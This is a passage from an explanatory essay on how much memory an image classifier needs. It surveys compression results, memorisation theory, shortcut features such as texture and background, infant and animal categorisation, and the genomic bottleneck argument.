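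In practice nobody can calculate those likelihoods, so the theorem doesn't show how to write a small file. It also assumes that the network fits its training labels well without its weights revealing all of them. Yang and colleagues can't check this directly, so they tested a prediction instead. If the regret measures how much a network has absorbed from its particular training set, networks with more regret should have a larger gap between their performance on training pictures and on new ones. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between regret and this gap was 0.92. An older estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.08 with the gap in classification error. The correlation between regret and the gap was also above 0.9 for 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, though three that had barely learned the training set had negative regret, which can't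 be a description length.

### Small files that rebuild a network

Other methods produce files that work without the training pictures. Li and colleagues (2018) trained networks whose weights could move from their random starting values only along a limited number of random directions. A seed reproduces the starting weights and the directions, so the file only has to store the seed and the distance moved along each direction, much as in Dhayalkar's kilobyte models. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of directions that gives about 90 per cent of normal performance. It was 290 for a small CNN on handwritten digits and 2,900 for a similar network on CIFAR-10.

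Random directions are much less effective on ImageNet, where SqueezeNet needed more than 500,000 of them. Storing one 32-bit number for each direction takes over 2 MB, more than four times the size of SqueezeNet after Deep Compression. A large intrinsic dimension may therefore only mean that random directions are a poor way to describe a network.

Zhou et al. and Lotfi et al. also had to make files as small as possible, because their guarantees about errors on new pictures depend on file size. For ImageNet, Zhou et al. used a network of 358 kilobytes. Lotfi et al. used 46.3 kilobytes, with a compressed MobileViT, a small network that combines convolution with a transformer.

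| Method | Pictures | Description length | Accuracy | Needs the training pictures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prequential code | Digits | 0.51 KB | 99.5% | Yes |
| Prequential code | CIFAR-10 | 5.7 KB | 93.3% | Yes |
| Random directions | Digits | 1.2 KB | 90% | No |
| Random directions | CIFAR-10 | 11.6 KB | 70% | No |
| Compression for a guarantee | Digits | 0.38 KB | at least 88% | No |
| Compression for a guarantee | ImageNet-1K | 46.3 KB | at least 6% | No |

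The guaranteed accuracy of 6 per cent is much lower than the 46.3-kilobyte network's actual accuracy. In the simplest version of the formula, the upper limit on the error rate is the training error plus √(b ln 2/2n), where b is the file's length in bits and n is the number of training pictures. The square root is about 0.32 here, so a limit of 94 per cent implies a training error of about 62 per cent. A tighter version of the formula would put it at about 74 per cent. The network therefore probably classified between a quarter and two fifths of its training pictures correctly. That is good for a file less than a four-hundredth of the size of EfficientNet-B0, but far below EfficientNet-B0's accuracy.

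*Position* (2025), a critique of attempts to explain why networks do well on new data, objects to such results because the compressed networks make many training errors, while ordinary networks make almost none. The guarantee may therefore reveal more about the compression method than about the original network. This is a serious objection to the explanation, but it matters less for the question of memory, which concerns the compressed file itself.

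Dataset distillation shrinks the training data instead of the network. (Another kind of distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one.) A program adjusts the pixels of a few artificial pictures until a network trained on them does well on real ones. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2018, used ten artificial pictures, one for each digit. A network trained on them from known starting weights reached about 94 per cent accuracy. At one byte per pixel, the ten pictures take up 7.8 kilobytes.

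For ImageNet-1K, storing one uncompressed artificial picture per category would take 151 MB, more than ConvNeXt-Tiny's weights. Smaller or heavily compressed pictures would take less, but the approach starts at a disadvantage to storing weights. It is mainly used to make training faster.

### Rare kinds of picture

These measurements don't explain why a classifier might need a large memory. The most developed argument, in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), concerns unusual kinds of pictures.

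Suppose that the pictures in each category fall into groups, such as tabbies asleep on a sofa and tabbies seen from below through a glass table. In many data sets, a few groups are common and many others are rare, and some have only one picture in the training set. Feldman counts a picture's label as memorised if networks usually get it right when they train on that picture, but not when they train on only the other pictures. If 95 per cent of networks get it right with the picture in the training set and 20 per cent without it, its memorisation score is the difference, 0.75.

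When a learner sees a single unusual example, it can't tell whether the example is a one-off or the only one it has from a group that makes up one picture in a million. Memorising the label is useful only in the second case, where it helps with every later member of the group. To avoid missing the useful examples, the learner has to memorise the useless ones too.

Feldman turns this into a theorem. In its simplest form,

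error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × m

where m is the average number of one-off training examples that the classifier gets wrong. The cost of each, τ, is the expected frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once in n training pictures:

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is a group's frequency and E is the average over the possible frequencies. The theorem also covers groups that appear more than once.

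Feldman gives an example with 50,000 groups and 50,000 training pictures, in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 per cent of the training pictures are then the only ones from their group, and τ is 0.47/n. A classifier that memorises none of them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. (17 per cent times 0.47 is 8 points, but with ten categories some guesses will be right.) Feldman concludes that compression that limits memorisation makes a model less accurate, especially on rare groups. This fits Hooker and colleagues' finding that pruning harms some categories much more than others.

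Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on real data sets, including ImageNet. To estimate memorisation scores, they trained many networks on random parts of the training set and compared those trained with a given picture to those trained without it. The memorised pictures were a mixture of mislabelled, odd, and correctly labelled but unusual examples. Removing them from the training set reduced accuracy significantly. They also found many cases where removing one training picture made networks misclassify a particular test picture that looked similar.

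This is good evidence that networks benefit from memorising rare examples. But some of the test pictures may be near-copies of training pictures, taken by the same photographer and showing the same object. Using memory to store those training pictures improves a network's ImageNet score more than it improves its ability to recognise cats.

### What memorisation costs in bytes

Feldman's theorem is about errors and doesn't give a number of bytes. If 17 per cent of ImageNet's training pictures, or about 218,000, were the only ones of their kind, their labels would take up 0.27 MB. That is well under 5.5 MB, which is 1 per cent of VGG-16's size, but slightly over 1 per cent of EfficientNet-B0's. A classifier would also need to store something about how the memorised pictures look, so that it could recognise new pictures that resemble them.

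Even if the 17 per cent is right, the figure isn't a minimum. The theorem compares a classifier with the best one any method could learn from the same data. EfficientNet-B0 gets more than a fifth of the validation pictures wrong, so a classifier that only has to match it could leave out many rare groups.

The theorem also assumes that, for many groups, a learner can't work out the right label from the other groups. This amounts to assuming that a cat's features are separate pieces of information, which anyone who believes in a simple core would reject. A good rule about shape and viewpoint might let a learner recognise a tabby seen from below without any example of one.

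The theorem concerns learning, while the hundredfold claim concerns the finished file. A learner has to memorise rare examples because the training data don't show which ones will be useful. Someone with a second large set of photographs could find out which ones are, and delete the rest from the classifier without making it less accurate.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples may also help a classifier recognise new combinations of rare features. This could save memory. If a classifier could combine 100 unusual cat coats with 100 unusual poses, it would need 200 entries to cover 10,000 combinations.

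If classifiers had to memorise pictures as well as labels, the label budget could not be used to estimate how much memory they need. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, describe problems in which any sufficiently accurate classifier has to contain nearly all the information in many of its training examples, whatever the training method and type of model. In one of these problems, the members of each group share certain features and differ at random in the others. A learner that has seen only one member of a group can't tell which features are shared, so it has to store all of that member's features.

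Matching the accuracy of today's CNNs on ImageNet can't require storing 218,000 pictures in full. That would take 33 gigabytes, while EfficientNet-B0 has 21 MB of weights, or about 17 bytes per training picture. Photographs differ from the examples in Brown and colleagues' problems because most of their features are common to many groups. A network trained on a million other pictures can therefore predict fairly well which details of a new one will matter.

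Later work supports this reply. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) proves that some simple problems require memorisation when a learner has a single relevant example, and that the amount required falls as the number of examples grows. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear whether the proofs that memorisation is necessary apply to more typical data sets.

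Fitting mislabelled pictures also takes memory. Epstein (2022), in *On the Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Classifiers*, considers the shortest two-category classifier that gets every training label right. On average, its length is at least the number of bits of randomness in the labels and, apart from a small term, at most that number plus the length of the shortest description of how the pictures and labels arise. If 5 per cent of 1.28 million cat-or-dog labels were wrong at random, fitting the mistakes alone would take about 46 kilobytes. A classifier that ignored them could be smaller and would do better on correctly labelled pictures. Epstein leaves open how short a classifier can be if it may make a few errors, which is the case that matters for the hundredfold claim.

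### Accuracy against size

Accuracy keeps rising slowly as networks grow. ConvNeXt V2, for example, gains six percentage points between its version with about 9 million weights and its version with 660 million. If recognition had a simple core, one might expect accuracy to stop rising once a network was large enough to hold it. The long tail could explain why accuracy keeps rising, since each increase in size would leave room for rarer kinds of picture.

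But a larger network may also do better because, as Wilson argues, training finds good solutions more easily in it. Those solutions may not need all the weights. The compressed EfficientNet-B6 stored as many numbers as EfficientNet-B0 but was nearly four points more accurate. The number of weights in an ordinary network is therefore a poor measure of how much memory its accuracy requires.

Comparing networks that people have tried hard to shrink is more informative. The 46-kilobyte MobileViT probably classifies between 25 and 40 per cent of its training pictures correctly. Among the larger compressed networks, accuracy still rises steadily with size, from 57.5 per cent for SqueezeNet at 0.47 MB to 78.5 per cent for EfficientNet-B3 at 3.3 MB, although these networks also differ in design and compression method.

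Each of these sizes is only what someone has achieved, so a better method could reduce any of them. To meet the hundredfold claim against EfficientNet-B0, that method would have to make the compressed EfficientNet-B3 about 16 times smaller while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy.

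## What recognising a cat depends on

The post questions the hundredfold claim because recognising a cat seems to require knowledge of animals, bodies and moving objects. We can test that premise without measuring memory, by looking at what a classifier needs to recognise cats correctly. If a network can do well on ImageNet without learning how a cat's parts fit together, that knowledge can't be what fills its memory.

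### Adding up small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks of this kind, called BagNets. A BagNet classifies a photograph in three steps:

1. For each small square patch of the photograph, it computes 2,048 numbers from the pixels of that patch alone.
2. A linear classifier, the same for every patch, turns these numbers into a score for each of the thousand categories.
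3. The BagNet averages the scores over all the patches and picks the category with the highest average.

Suppose a photograph has only three patches, which a BagNet scores 4, 1 and 1 for tabby and 3, 2 and 0 for tiger cat. The averages are 2 and 1.67, so the BagNet classifies the photograph as a tabby. The positions of the patches don't affect the result, so five loose wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle does.

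With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, each covering about 0.6 per cent of the picture, top-5 accuracy was 80.5 per cent, similar to AlexNet's. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, it was 87.6 per cent. Hand-designed systems that counted visual words had reached at most 75 per cent.

The rule for combining the evidence is very simple, but computing the evidence takes a lot of memory. A patch of 17 by 17 pixels has 867 colour values, so a table of all possible patches would be far too large, and a BagNet needs a deep network to compute the scores. That network is a ResNet-50 with many of its 3 by 3 filters replaced by 1 by 1 filters. Replacing all of them would still leave about 15.5 million of ResNet-50's 25.6 million weights, or 62 MB at 32 bits each. Ignoring the arrangement of parts therefore saves at most 40 per cent of the weights.

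The patch scores don't have to be precise. Brendel and Bethge replaced every score with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 if it was below. With a well-chosen threshold, top-5 accuracy fell by only 3 or 4 points. This doesn't shrink the file, because the network still has to compute the scores, but a cruder network might be good enough.

Some useful patches have little to do with the object. BagNets often recognise a tench, a large fish, by the fingers in front of it, because anglers like to be photographed holding their catch. Other useful patches show parts of the object itself, such as a typewriter's keys or a flamingo's beak. For many animals, eyes and legs provide much of the evidence.

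Ordinary CNNs work partly in the same way. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs to remove the overall shapes but keep the textures, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, while people found many of the pictures very hard to recognise. Deeper networks such as ResNet-152 depend more on the relationships between distant parts of a picture, so a BagNet is a poorer model of them.

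### Texture, shape and background

A cat's shape and the texture of its fur normally indicate the same category. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and networks on pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Each picture had to be assigned to one of 16 categories. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, compared with 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 per cent for VGG-16.

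The same weakness can appear with ordinary photographs. Khurshudov (2015), in *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, gave a network a photograph of a sofa with a leopard-print cover, and the network labelled it as one of the big cats. He suggested that spots are the easiest way to tell leopards, jaguars and cheetahs apart, and that leopard-print sofas are too rare in the training pictures to affect training.

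To find out whether a CNN can learn to use shape, Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the texture of a randomly chosen painting. They trained networks on either the ordinary photographs or the repainted ones, and tested each network on new pictures of the type it was trained on.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, ordinary photographs | Top-5 accuracy, repainted photographs |
|---|---|---|
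| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Small patches are nearly enough to classify ImageNet photographs, but not the repainted pictures. After training on the repainted pictures, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. A version trained on both sets and then again on the ordinary photographs reached 76.7 per cent top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, slightly above the usual 76.1 per cent. All these versions have the same number of weights, so the network could learn about shape without more memory.

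Some later networks rely on shape much more than the CNNs of 2012 to 2015. In 2023, Google researchers reported a shape bias of about 87 per cent for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. But ResNet-50 came close with about a thousandth of the weights, so the choice of training pictures may matter more than the size of the network.

Even when a CNN uses shape, it may use only small pieces of it. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* reports that CNNs can learn how parts relate to one another when the pictures have little texture. But on a set of sketches, the features they needed covered no more than 4 or 5 per cent of the picture.

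Backgrounds are another shortcut. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, recall that fish were easy to detect in Caltech101, an older test, because no other category had water in the background. They say that backgrounds remain a problem in ImageNet. Viewpoint also affects detection. When they moved a virtual camera around a sofa, a detector's score for finding it ranged from 0.1 to the maximum of 1.0.

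Yuille and Liu agree with the post's author that human vision relies on a lot of knowledge about the world. But their examples show how well a network can do on a standard test without that knowledge.

### A toy model that passed the test

In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) tried a deliberately crude model on Caltech101, then the leading test of object recognition. The model imitates only the first stage of visual processing in a primate's cortex. It applies 96 wave-like filters, covering 16 directions and six degrees of fineness. A formula determines all the filters, and only the standard classifier applied to their output learns from the pictures.

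The model has no mechanism for recognising an object that has moved, turned or changed size. It was still 61 per cent accurate with 15 training pictures per category and 67 per cent accurate with 30. Guessing among the 102 categories would have been less than 1 per cent accurate. The model matched or outperformed the best published systems.

Pinto and colleagues then tested the model on what should have been a much easier task, telling cars from planes. They used computer graphics to control each object's position, size and pose. As they increased the variation, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Training on fifteen times as many pictures helped very little. In Caltech101, photographers had usually framed the object neatly, and certain backgrounds often appeared with certain categories, so the model could do well without handling much variation.

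A small classifier might likewise use shortcuts to match a CNN on ImageNet without being able to recognise objects in general. It would still satisfy the thought experiment, which only requires a classifier as good as a CNN, since CNNs use shortcuts too. But it would be weak evidence that a simple algorithm can recognise objects in general. A better comparison would also test both classifiers on pictures with unfamiliar backgrounds, poses and textures.

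### Infants who have seen a dozen cats

Adults know a lot about cats, which makes it hard to tell how much of that knowledge they use to recognise one. In *Evidence for representations of perceptually similar natural categories*, Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz (1993) tested whether babies of three or four months, who know very little about animals, can tell cats from dogs.

The method relies on babies' tendency to look longer at new kinds of things. Twelve babies saw 12 photographs of cats, two at a time, for a total of 90 seconds. They then saw a new cat next to a new dog and spent 65 per cent of their looking time on the dog. A separate group that had seen no pictures beforehand showed no preference for dogs. The babies seem to have formed a category that included the new cat but not the dog.

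Twelve other babies saw dogs first, and then looked equally long at the new cat and the new dog. Quinn and colleagues suspected this was because the dogs had varied too much. With a less varied set of dogs, two more groups of babies spent 63 and 65 per cent of their time looking at the cat.

The animals in the photographs differed in shape, colour and orientation. But each picture showed one animal, sitting or standing, against something simple such as grass or a plain backdrop, and all the animals were nearly the same size. This is much less variation than a baby sees at home.

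The babies may have needed only a few cues. In eight experiments, Quinn and Eimas (1996) found that infants needed to see the head and face, and nothing more, to form a category of cats that excluded dogs (*Perceptual Cues That Permit Categorical Differentiation of Animal Species by Infants*). *Perceptual categorization of cat and dog silhouettes by 3- to 4-month-old infants* (2001) reports that babies of this age can also tell the two animals apart by their silhouettes.

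A tiny network can reproduce this behaviour. French, Mareschal and colleagues (2004), in *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization*, described each animal by ten measurements, including the length of its legs, nose and ears and the distance between its eyes. Their network passes the ten numbers through eight neurons and is trained to reproduce them. Once it has been trained on cats, a large error means the new animal doesn't resemble those cats. The network has 178 weights and biases, which take up 712 bytes at 32 bits each.

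In the original pictures, the cats' measurements mostly fell within the range of the dogs', so most cats could pass for dogs but not the reverse. French and colleagues then chose new pictures in which the cats varied and the dogs were similar to one another. The network's behaviour reversed, which led them to predict that babies' behaviour would too, and a test of 24 babies bore this out. After seeing dogs, the babies spent 73 per cent of their time looking at the new cat. After seeing cats, they spent 56 per cent looking at the new dog, which was not reliably different from an even split.

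Adults sorted the new pictures into cats and dogs almost perfectly, so the animals were still easy to identify. The babies' categories depended on which pictures they had just seen, so they probably weren't using knowledge about cats from elsewhere.

But the 712 bytes cover only the easy part of the task. People measured the ears and noses for the network, whereas a baby's visual system has to find them in the photograph. Biederman's short descriptions of objects also left out the step of finding features in the image.

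The babies' visual systems had also had time to develop. If a baby is awake nine hours a day and sees one new view every second, it sees over three million in 100 days, more than the number of training photographs in ImageNet. Even a few weeks' difference in age matters. The review *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood* describes experiments in which two-month-olds formed a category of mammals that excluded furniture, but not a category of cats that excluded other animals.

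### Pigeons, honeybees and chicks

Pigeons can learn categories that they are unlikely to understand. *Mechanisms of object recognition* describes the first published study of this kind, in which Herrnstein and Loveland gave pigeons food for pecking at photographs with people in them, but not at other photographs. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* lists later successes. For example, pigeons learned to tell cubist paintings from impressionist ones, and harmless breast tissue from cancerous tissue in microscope images.

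Success on the training pictures isn't enough to show that an animal has learned a category. *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers* reports an experiment with X-ray images of breast lumps, in which the signs of cancer are extremely subtle. After almost 12 weeks of training, one pair of pigeons was right about 80 per cent of the time and another pair about 60 per cent. All of them failed on new images, so they had probably memorised the training images.

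The evidence from honeybees is weaker because they only had to remember one of two pictures, which is much easier than recognising any face, let alone any cat. In *Does Holistic Processing Require a Large Brain?*, 12 bees learned to tell one photograph of a human face from another. They chose correctly 86.3 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of the time when they saw only the inner parts of the faces.

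*Insect Brains Use Image Interpolation Mechanisms to Recognise Rotated Objects* tested whether bees can recognise faces from different angles. The bees got sugar water for correct choices and bitter quinine for wrong ones, and training and testing each bee typically took six or seven hours. The experiment varied the viewpoint but still used very few faces.

A small brain also doesn't necessarily have a small memory. A honeybee has about a million neurons, but they may have around a billion connections. At one bit per connection, that would be 125 MB, more than ResNet-50 takes up at 32 bits per weight.

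Researchers can control everything a newly hatched chick has seen. In 2013, Justin Wood reported raising chicks in chambers where the only object was a virtual one on a screen, which they saw from a narrow range of angles. They could later recognise it from angles they had never seen. Wood and his colleagues have since trained vision transformers on simulated views from inside such a chamber, and the networks could solve the same task. Recognising an object from a new angle therefore doesn't require varied visual experience. But the chicks had to tell apart only two objects, and the pictures varied only in viewpoint.

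### How little of a picture is enough

People can recognise objects from surprisingly small fragments. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest such fragments in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*. Ullman explains in a lecture that if people recognise a picture of, say, 50 by 50 pixels, a program makes five slightly smaller versions. Four lose a strip along two edges, and the fifth keeps the whole picture at a lower resolution. New people then try to recognise each version. The search continues until it reaches a picture that most people recognise but whose five smaller versions most people don't.

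Each person could see only one version of each picture, because a larger version would reveal what a smaller one showed. The search therefore took about 15,000 people, though it started from only ten pictures. Some of the final fragments were 15 or 20 pixels across.

Recognition often fell sharply at the last step. The share of people who recognised one fragment of a horse fell from 93 to 3 per cent after a change that is hard to see. For a fragment of a boat, it fell from 80 per cent to zero when one sharp corner was removed. Ullman was surprised that so many people failed at the same point, since they must have seen different horses and boats. He concluded that people use very similar features.

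Networks of the time did badly on these fragments. A deep network that had learned to recognise whole aeroplanes got only 3 or 4 per cent right on fragments of them, and further training on fragments raised this to about 60 per cent. The networks also lacked the sudden drop. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* gives the average drop as 71 percentage points for people and 14 for machines. The comparison may be unfair, because the search had found the places where people fail, and a network may fail suddenly at different places. A later study searched for the places where a machine fails suddenly.

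These experiments show that a recogniser can work from a small part of a picture, but they don't show that it can work with little memory. Identifying an animal from the corner of its eye may take more stored knowledge than identifying it from its whole body. But a full photograph contains many overlapping fragments that would each be enough alone. A classifier that always gets the full photograph could ignore most of them and still be right, so matching a CNN may take much less memory than matching human vision.

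### What a genome can hold

Some of what vision requires is present at birth, so it must be inherited through the genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador has argued that inborn abilities must have a compact description, because a genome is far too small to list all of a brain's connections. Researchers call this limit the genomic bottleneck.

The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024). Each pair has four possible forms and so holds 2 bits, which makes 800 MB for the whole genome. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections. Naming the neuron at the end of a connection takes 37 bits, so a plain list of the connections would take about 460 terabytes, nearly 600,000 times as much as the genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the mismatch at a factor of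 at least a million.

The genome's 800 MB is more than twice the size of ConvNeXt-Base at 32 bits per weight. The genome also describes the rest of the body, and nobody knows what share of it concerns vision. If the share were 1 per cent, it would take up 8 MB, more than the compressed EfficientNet-B3. If it were 0.1 per cent, it would take up 0.8 MB. So the argument shows that the description of a brain's wiring can be very short relative to the wiring's size, but not that it is shorter than a CNN.

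Researchers have tried the same approach with artificial networks. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes a method in which a small "genomic" network produces the weights of a larger one. Suppose two layers of 1,000 neurons have a million weights between them. Each neuron gets a label of 10 bits. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. With 50 neurons in its middle layer, it has 1,101 weights and biases, about 1/900 of the million it replaces. Training changes only the small network. A second version produces a range of likely values for each weight and draws one at random.

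As with Dhayalkar's kilobyte models, the weights that the small network is able to produce may not be accurate enough for a hard task.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that networks made in this way did as well as ordinary ones on two simple tasks, and that their weights were far easier to compress. The tasks, neither of which involved recognising photographs, were to work out whether a count is odd or even, and to remember an item and compare it with a later one. In the ordinary networks, some of the weights for the easier task were harder to compress.

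One objection to the genome argument is that evolution did an enormous amount of work to find such a compact description. *The Genomic Code* (2024) describes the genome as a compressed model of the organism, which evolution encoded over many generations and each individual decodes as it grows. The amount of work this took is a good reason to doubt that a person could write down a simple core by hand, or that anyone will find one soon. But it doesn't make the description any longer, because the failed variants don't take up space in the genome, just as a CNN's file doesn't include the computation used to train it.

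The other objection is more serious for the hundredfold claim. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* describes the genome as supplying rules for growth, after which the brain's own activity and the animal's experience shape the connections. A baby stores what it learns in its first three months in its brain, and the size of its genome doesn't limit how much that is. A classifier on a phone has to recognise cats as soon as it is installed, so its file must include both what the baby inherited and whatever the baby has learned that the task requires.
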